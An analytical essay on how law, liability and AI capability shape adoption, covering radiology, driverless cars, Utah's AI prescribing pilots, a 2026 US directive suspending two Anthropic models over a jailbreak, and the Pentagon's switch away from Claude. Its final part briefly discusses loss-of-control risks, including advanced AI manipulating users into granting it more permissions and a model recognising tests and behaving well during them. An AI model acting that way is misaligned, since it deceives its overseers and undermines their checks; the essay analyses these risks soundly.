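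Under a sign-off rule, AI may do the work but a person must approve it. Better AI can shorten that review, as in the example of the lawyer and the contracts, but can't eliminate it.

Liability makes AI's mistakes expensive but doesn't forbid its use. As with the dental practice's checks, the more a mistake costs, the rarer mistakes must be before it pays to let AI work alone. As AI improves, fewer mistakes lead to fewer claims, so liability discourages its use less even if the law stays the same. But an insurer may refuse to cover a system if it can't estimate how often the system fails, so a clinic needs both a good system and evidence that it is good. Liability might eventually encourage the use of AI, if patients began to sue clinics that had not used it.

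### More products and more radiologists

Demand for radiologists has held up since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them because AI would read medical images better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. American radiology programmes still offered a record 1,208 training places that year, 4% more than the year before, according to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

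Limited capability is part of the reason. Most of the products detect one kind of finding, such as bleeding in the brain, while a radiologist has to notice whatever a scan shows. Mousa also reports that a model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from hospitals it was not trained on. The sepsis tool failed in a similar way when it moved from old records to the wards.

The law adds to this, since the FDA has cleared most of these products as aids for a doctor, who remains responsible for the report. Some malpractice insurers also exclude claims that arise from AI. And reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in one study that Mousa cites. The rest went to work such as advising other doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans.

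If better AI halved the time a radiologist spends reading scans, but the radiologist still had to sign every report, the radiologist would save 18% of the working day and could handle about 22% more patients (1/0.82). If the law also let AI read every scan alone, the radiologist would save the other 18% spent reading and could handle about 56% more patients than today (1/0.64). Neither change would necessarily reduce the number of radiologists, because doctors may order more scans when results come back faster.

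Changing the law alone would have had a limited effect with the AI products of 2025, because a hospital allowed to use a bleeding detector without a radiologist would still have needed one to read everything else on the scan. Regulators have already allowed AI to work without a specialist when the task is narrow enough. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a specialist interpreting them. Radiologists' continued employment is therefore weak evidence that the law is holding back AI that could replace them.

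### Driverless cars after two decades of work

For most of their history, self-driving cars were not good enough to drive alone. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the general public near Phoenix only in 2020. Arizona had welcomed such companies for years, so a more permissive law would have done little to bring that date forward. Better software would have brought it forward, but developers could improve the software only as fast as they could safely test it on the road.

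Regulatory permission matters more now that driverless cars work. In California a company needs one agency's approval to operate driverless cars and another's to charge passengers. In August 2023 the state let Waymo and its rival Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

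In 2017, Texas passed a law that allowed driverless cars and prevented cities from setting their own rules for them. By 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers in Austin without a driver. New York City gave Waymo permission to test its cars in August 2025, but the company had to keep a specialist behind the wheel because state law required a driver.

Waymo could therefore run its cars without a driver in Austin but not in New York. The comparison isn't perfect, since New York has more snow and denser traffic, and Waymo might have kept a person in the car there at first anyway. But New York's law required a driver even on dry, empty streets. Better software would have let the service grow faster in Austin, where the law was already permissive, but it would not have removed the driver in New York.

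### Utah changes the rule and keeps the liability

Utah's prescribing pilots come closer to a case where the law changes but the AI stays the same. The state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Under the Utah Code, the office can make agreements that let a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" that use. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign. An agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of a year each, and the state can end it at any time.

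The first prescribing pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes a chatbot that asks patients about their medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Without Utah's waiver, only licensed professionals could have approved the renewals.

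Utah planned to reduce the doctors' checks in three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample.

The state later made it harder to leave the first phase by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. Originally Doctronic needed only 250 in total, so a group might have moved on with hardly any cases of its own. Even if 250 renewals produce no serious mistake, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such mistakes is below about 1.2%, which might be reassuring for an ordinary skin cream but not for a drug that can kill.

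Early results were encouraging but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, most of which were to be measured later. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by tricking the system. According to a State of Utah presentation, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This is a better standard than perfect agreement, which the clinicians themselves wouldn't meet.

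On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every decision. This addresses the worry about immediate harm, but not what would happen once that review ended. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office. Doctors have relevant expertise as well as a professional interest in who may prescribe, so their objection deserves serious consideration but isn't decisive.

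In October 2026 Utah went further and let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes different checks on this pilot from those in the state's Q&A on such pilots.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription (100 patients) | Two physicians approve every prescription |
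| 2 | AI prescribes and a physician reviews daily (500 patients) | Physicians review weekly, after the fact |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly |

Doctors could spend far less time checking an AI's prescriptions without any change in the AI. Suppose a check takes two minutes. Two physicians who check every prescription spend a combined four minutes on each, while one who checks a tenth of them spends an average of 12 seconds per prescription. Having two physicians check everything may take more of doctors' time than ordinary prescribing does, so allowing AI to prescribe may save little time until the checks become lighter.

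To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic treatment. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. After a serious harm or a critical failure, physicians must again review every prescription.

Utah relaxed the licensing requirement and later the sign-off requirement, but kept liability. A physician's name and licence number stay on every prescription, even those the physician has not seen. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Patients can therefore still sue, so if the AI makes expensive mistakes, the company and its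 doctors have a reason to keep checking more than the rules require.

Under the old rules, a better AI could have drafted prescriptions for a doctor to approve but could never have issued them alone, so the law had to change. Utah kept the change narrow because it did not trust AI with much. Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments for adults with mild or moderate acne, and it can't prescribe pills. The state says it is less willing to test AI when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. Utah might have started with something more ambitious if the system had been more capable.

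Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state such as Utah can waive only its own rules, and that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme. If the FDA changed its mind, it could block the system despite Utah's approval.

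### A model withdrawn in one evening

Utah loosened a rule for a product with limited powers, but in June 2026 the US government restricted two models because it feared what people could do with them.

Early that month, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced models. According to the R Street Institute, the order set a 30-day window for the government's voluntary pre-release reviews and ruled out any mandatory licence. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) adds that Trump had delayed an earlier version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China.

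On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because that was the only way to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish the order or its evidence, so outsiders could not check the company's account.

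The legal basis is uncertain for the same reason. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Lawfare reports that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

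According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export rules are hard to apply to a model's future answers, because those answers do not exist yet and the department has said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it. The government could instead have put the models themselves on its control list, but it had rescinded the rule that would have created the category needed to do so.

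After two weeks, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reports. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW says this followed commitments by Anthropic, including one to look proactively for security problems. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only.

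Capability had the opposite effect here from its effect in Utah. A model that was better at finding software flaws would probably have worried the government more. Better safeguards might have prevented the order, though Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. The models and the statute were the same on 11 June and 13 June, and only the government's decision to use the statute had changed.

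That decision ended access to two models but apparently had little effect on the use of AI. Most of the developers Hua tracked switched to an older model, and their work did not measurably suffer. The decision may have had a larger effect on trust. An industry source told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. A hospital abroad that planned to rely on such a model would have good reason to keep a second supplier or wait, but nobody has yet measured how many customers reacted this way.

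### The argument that incentives will win

Some economists think that rules like these can only delay AI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether regulation could prevent growth of more than 30% a year once AI can replace workers throughout the economy. They judge this unlikely because a country that held back would give up a technology worth far more than any recent invention, along with what could be an overwhelming military advantage.

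There is a serious case that law could hold AI back. Training an advanced model requires enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to hide, so governments could restrict large training runs. They could also use intellectual property law to limit training data, or bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it. A visible disaster might frighten them into doing so.

But training also becomes cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, and that the price of computing power halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued for five years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost between about $2.5 million and $19 million. A government that wanted to keep the same capability out of reach would have to monitor many more companies each year. Erdil and Besiroglu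 also point to the human brain as evidence that intelligence may ultimately need very little energy and data, so effective control might one day require surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

Their historical example is England, which banned textile machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints, and Parliament gave up the bans in the 1840s. They also expect rules on AI to resemble the control of nuclear weapons more than the regulation of nuclear power. Governments have wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to evade or reject agreements, while the incentives to resist strict rules on nuclear power were weaker.

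The comparison with nuclear weapons supports their argument less than it seems. Only nine countries have the weapons eight decades after the first one, so even imperfect control has kept most countries from getting them. The countries that have them also try to stop others from getting them. The June directive looked similar, since it aimed to keep foreigners away from American models. Military rivalry can therefore make a government eager to build AI but reluctant to let people use it.

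A government can also want AI for its army without allowing it in clinics. Nuclear power may be the better comparison for civilian uses. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023, although both could have used much the same technology. Texas and New York similarly differ over driverless cars.

Smuggling is another weak point. A manufacturer abroad could copy a smuggled machine and use it without England's permission. A clinic that secretly let AI prescribe would need pharmacies to accept the prescriptions and insurers to pay for them, and any injured patient could expose it. Rules about who may do a job in one place are therefore easier to enforce than rules about who may possess a technology. The government could also withdraw Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic ran it on computers it controlled, but nobody could have recalled a model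 that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Still, none of the four cases refutes Erdil and Besiroglu. They write about AI that could multiply the output of whole economies, and the profit from prescribing acne cream is tiny by comparison. Some of the evidence supports them. Concern about China delayed the executive order, the controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and Utah continued its first pilot although most of its medical board wanted it suspended. If AI could do most work well, a state that banned it would lose businesses and patients to states that allowed it.

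They accept that regulation can postpone AI's effects, though they doubt it can hold growth down for several decades. A ten-year delay matters little to a forecast for the century, but it may matter more to a patient or a radiologist than anything else about the technology.

### Whether rules loosen once AI works

If officials relax a rule because AI has improved, capability and law are not independent causes. In the earlier example, a law bars 60 of 100 firms from using AI. Doubling AI's value raises the number of adopters from eight to 16, repealing the law instead raises it to 20, and doing both raises it to 40. Made separately, the two changes add eight and 12 firms, for a total of 20. Made together, they add 32, so 12 firms adopt only because both changed.

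If the legislature repeals the law because better AI has convinced it that the old risk is gone, one could credit capability with all 32 adoptions. But only eight firms would have adopted AI if the legislature had ignored the improvement. How much a better model speeds up diffusion therefore depends on how readily the people who make the rules choose to change them in response to evidence.

Under Utah's agreements, a company's AI must meet a numerical standard before the company can move to the next phase of a pilot, and officials must still approve the move. The state says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". The FDA's 2018 decision on diabetic eye disease followed the same logic. California applied it in reverse when it suspended Cruise's permission because of an accident and doubts about the company's honesty.

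Elsewhere, the link between proven ability and looser rules is weaker. New York kept requiring a driver while driverless cars were carrying passengers in other states. Legislators there may have doubted that results from Phoenix would hold in Manhattan, or cared about taxi drivers' jobs, which safer cars would not protect. When an ability is itself dangerous, proof of it is a reason to tighten the rules, as the government did in June.

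Law also affects capability. Doctronic can't show how its system performs on thousands of ordinary patients until it has permission to treat them, and Waymo could not learn to handle city traffic without permission to drive in it. Utah's AI office says that gathering evidence is the main reason for its agreements. A state that demands proof before allowing any trial has to rely on results from places that allowed trials first, and if every state did this, nobody would produce the proof.

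## Whether wide use of AI adds up to unified control

How much control an AI system has depends on where people deploy it as well as on what it can do. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control. Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI interacts with, such as an electricity grid or a bank. Access is what it can reach, such as the internet, a customer database or other software. Permissions are the actions it may take, such as running code or moving money.

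### A chatbot for letters and an agent for payments

Suppose a dental practice uses a chatbot to draft letters to patients. The chatbot gets only what the receptionist pastes in and can't send anything, so a bad letter does harm only if the receptionist sends it. The practice also has an agent that pays suppliers. It reads invoices, has access to the bank account, and may make up to ten payments a day of up to $500 each without approval. If the manager checks the account every morning, a fault can cost the practice at most $5,000 before someone notices. Both systems could run on the same model, with the same underlying ability but different access and permissions.

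It is hard to judge whether an AI system is critical by looking at one deployment at a time. One practice's payments hardly matter to the economy. But if 20,000 practices use the same agent and a flaw hits them all on the same day, together they could lose $100 million, even though none put more than $5,000 at risk. A system can therefore become critical through many small decisions that nobody would describe as handing over control.

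*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires and checking how a failure could spread through connected systems. It also warns that very advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists further hazards. One is that a system may act faster than people can detect a problem and step in, which the daily limit on payments protects against. Another is that people may depend on a system so much that shutting it down is unsafe, as would happen if the practice dismissed its bookkeeper and nobody else knew which suppliers to pay.

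Limits like these take time and money, so Bengio and colleagues expect competition to pressure organisations to loosen them. But even with very loose limits, wide use of AI would amount to unified control only if the systems in different sectors pursued the same aims and nobody could revoke their authority.

### Few suppliers and rented computers

If one company steered AI in many sectors, it would probably be a model supplier. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on connecting their own software to AI models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. By this measure, concentration rose from about 2,800 to 4,100 in a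 year. Under the American competition authorities' 2023 guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

The leaders have changed quickly, however. OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 25% in the two years to mid-2025, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*, which used earlier Menlo Ventures data. Many customers also use more than one supplier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) covers American businesses' October payments through Ramp, a corporate card provider. Of these businesses, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid some AI supplier. The first two figures add up to 28.6 points more than the third, so at least half of the businesses that paid for AI paid both companies.

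A supplier's share of spending is also a poor measure of how many sectors it reaches. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and most of that 1% are venture-backed technology, finance and technical service companies. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Anthropic's 55% share therefore mostly reflects the use of AI to write software.

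Computing power may become more concentrated than it is now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast in the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) that the two companies would soon control most of the world's AI computing power. He said they were taking about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026.

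According to the newsletter The AI Corner, Patel reasons that the leading developers' computing power triples each year while everyone else's doubles. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 units out of 100 at the end of 2025, they would have 540 out of 1,180 three years later, or 46%, and would pass half during 2029. If they started with 15, they would have only 37% at the end of 2028. On these assumptions the forecast is somewhat early, though Patel may be excluding older chips from "usable" computing power. Epoch AI also expects the two companies to gain share, but notes that once they use most of the world's chips, their growth can't outpace chip production for long.

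OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and competes with both developers while renting to them. Anthropic also rents a whole data centre from another rival, SpaceXAI. These suppliers have a commercial reason to keep good customers, but a developer that tried to take control of other companies would depend on its competitors for the electricity and chips it needed to do so.

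### Different models, similar mistakes

Multiple suppliers offer less protection if their models all make similar judgments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three models improves accuracy about as much as averaging 1.2 forecasters with unrelated errors. For three people with a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is about 2.1 forecasters.

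The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. When something unlikely happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, however they reasoned. This is true of people too, but the human range comes from earlier research that used different questions. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

A different measure gives a similar result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models agreed more often if they shared a developer or underlying design, and also if they were individually more accurate. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

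Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Suppose a bank's model wrongly approves 5% of loans. If a second model catches 90% of those mistakes, 0.5% of loans are still wrongly approved. If the second model instead shares half of the first one's mistakes and catches 90% of the rest, 2.75% of loans are wrongly approved, over five times as many. A bank that bought its second model from another developer might overestimate how independent the check is.

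Shared errors still don't amount to common direction. If every bank's model underestimates plumbers' incomes, plumbers can't get loans anywhere, but nobody has decided to keep them from borrowing. A bank that discovered the mistake could make money by lending to them, so competition would tend to correct it. Competition wouldn't help plumbers if an owner could make every bank refuse them.

### What people let agents do

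Agents now do much of the work that people ask of language models. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80% of the text that models process on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Agent traffic there has grown 37-fold since February, while use by people has grown fivefold. Four in ten AI users have tried an agent.

None of these figures measures authority. An agent that reads a thousand files to fix a small bug processes far more text than one that transfers a million dollars. Someone who has tried an agent once may have only asked it to compare hotels. An advertisement in the Dylan Patel interview gives a better idea of what a personal agent may be allowed to do. Dwarkesh Patel describes how SpaceXAI's Grok Bot searched his emails and private messages, read the credits of documentaries he liked, and drew up a shortlist of video editors to hire.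 The agent had very wide access but only made suggestions. Letting it offer someone the job would require one more permission but no more access to his information.

Businesses are extending agents from programming to customer service. By Kharazian's figures, customer support teams' share of AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, probably because of chatbots that answer customers. Spending data can't show whether those chatbots are allowed to grant a refund or only explain how to request one. Some evidence suggests, though, that businesses rarely leave AI to run unattended. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that businesses' AI use over the day follows almost exactly the same pattern as their ordinary card payments, with no sign of "software factories" that work without people. Agents that worked independently would presumably also work at night.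 But a customer service agent would be busiest in the daytime even if unsupervised, so this is better evidence about programming than about customer service.

Users and the businesses they deal with both decide what an AI agent can reach. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that United Airlines, eBay and others are moving to block AI agents. A traveller can permit an agent to book flights, but the agent can book only with airlines that accept it.

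Access can be narrow even where an organisation is eager to use AI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed US official said the Pentagon's general AI portal couldn't connect to an inbox or let the official build agents. The official estimated that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. This is only one person's estimate, but it describes a deployment decision that gives up a lot of productivity to keep a model away from sensitive systems.

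In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. Most of the growth in agents' traffic came later, so their judgement needs updating. Since then, people seem to have given agents mainly more work and wider access, and much less often the final say over anything critical.

### The Pentagon changes its supplier

Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the US military's classified networks. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. In late February he gave Anthropic three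 days to accept such a term, and it refused. In March he designated Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The department argued that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It also said an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Officials said this made them doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

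On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk even if its motives are good. It accepted that Anthropic might have no switch, but said the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the military can't use systems "trapped in amber". The majority also took seriously the danger of a model shutting down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

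The argument about new versions applies to any customer. A hospital can test a model thoroughly and still find that the next version behaves differently, for reasons only the developer knows. If the hospital keeps the old version, it falls behind. But the court was deciding whether the government had enough support for its judgement, and it did not find that Anthropic had ever disabled anything. A California court had set aside a parallel designation in August, under a narrower law, and called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

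The legal question remains open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

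Whatever the courts decide, the dispute provides evidence about whether a customer can leave an AI provider. On 10 September, just after the 180 days had run out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the move away from Claude was about 90% complete. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake, Vincent reports. By then the Pentagon's portal offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. In October the technology chief of Palantir, whose military software had used Claude, said that replacing the model had not affected operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*.

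Both men had reason to say that the change went well. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubt that the military has found an adequate replacement and say it is struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the news reports they link to about this struggle date from March, when the work had barely begun. The Pentagon's own conduct is also some evidence of dependence. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use the company (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

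A very large customer can probably change its supplier in about half a year if rivals have models of similar quality. That is fast enough to escape a supplier whose terms have become unacceptable, but much too slow if the supplier turned hostile overnight or had to withdraw its models in an evening, as Anthropic did in June.

The dispute also shows that a supplier can refuse some uses of its AI without being able to direct the customer. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for two purposes, but it could not tell the military what to do instead, and its refusal stopped mattering once competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms. A refusal would have more effect if every capable supplier refused the same thing.

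### From a shared supplier to common direction

To gain unified control, a developer would have to change what its customers' AI systems decide without losing the customers. For example, it could try to help one lorry manufacturer by releasing an update that makes banks' models slightly more likely to approve loans to people who buy that company's lorries, and makes freight companies' models recommend those lorries.

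A small change would be hard to detect. If a bank normally approves half of such loans, it would have to compare about 19,000 decisions from before the update with 19,000 from after it to be reasonably sure that a rise of one percentage point was not chance. For a rise of ten points, about 190 decisions on each side would be enough. Influence strong enough to direct a whole sector is therefore much easier to notice than a slight bias, if someone looks. Customers who already pay a second supplier can also compare the two models' answers, although this reveals less if the models share a bias. A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them would be harder to catch.

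The people who receive the model's advice can also ignore it. If the model recommends a lorry that the company's mechanics dislike, a freight manager who knows this will buy another one. The developer would control such purchases only if its systems placed the orders themselves and nobody reviewed them, which depends on the permissions the systems are given. It would then need the same control in many sectors at once, and would have to keep its landlords and the government from intervening.

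AI systems could in principle coordinate without any owner directing them. Copies of one model in banks and freight companies might share an aim that nobody intended, and agents that deal with one another can communicate. But competing companies give those copies different instructions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence that would not require such coordination.

### What could bind customers, and what could free them

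Training an advanced model costs so much that few companies can afford it, and those with the most revenue can outbid the rest for chips. In their interview, Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel could not settle whether anything would counter this concentration. They expect continual learning, in which a model learns on the job, to increase it. A dental practice can now move its written instructions to another supplier's assistant in an afternoon. If its assistant had learned 1,000 small rules on the job, and teaching each one to a replacement took five minutes, the move would take about 83 hours. The practice could switch much more easily if it owned those lessons and could take them with it. Whether it could do so depends on contracts and law as much as on technology.

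Competition currently works against unified control. The share of Ramp's customers that paid SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%, and the average price of a given amount of AI text fell by 21% in a month, according to Kharazian. The Pentagon's decision also led both businesses and generals to look for alternatives. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that small defence companies were suddenly getting calls from commanders and investors.

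Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer firmer protection because the developer cannot withdraw or change a downloaded copy. Menlo Ventures estimates that they account for 19% of businesses' use of models, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If both figures cover the same customers, businesses pay less than a fifth as much per unit of use for open-weight models as for others. Spending figures therefore understate how much work runs on models that no supplier can withdraw. However, a hospital that wants this protection must find computers to run the model, and every hospital that downloads the same model gets the same flaws.

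Governments can end a supplier's hold, as the Pentagon did, but they could also act as the common owner that private suppliers lack. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If a government could impose its terms on every supplier, their models could all serve one set of aims even if the suppliers competed. The American government is still far from such control. Its demand concerned its own use of the models, Anthropic refused it and went to court, and one of the two courts ruled for the company.
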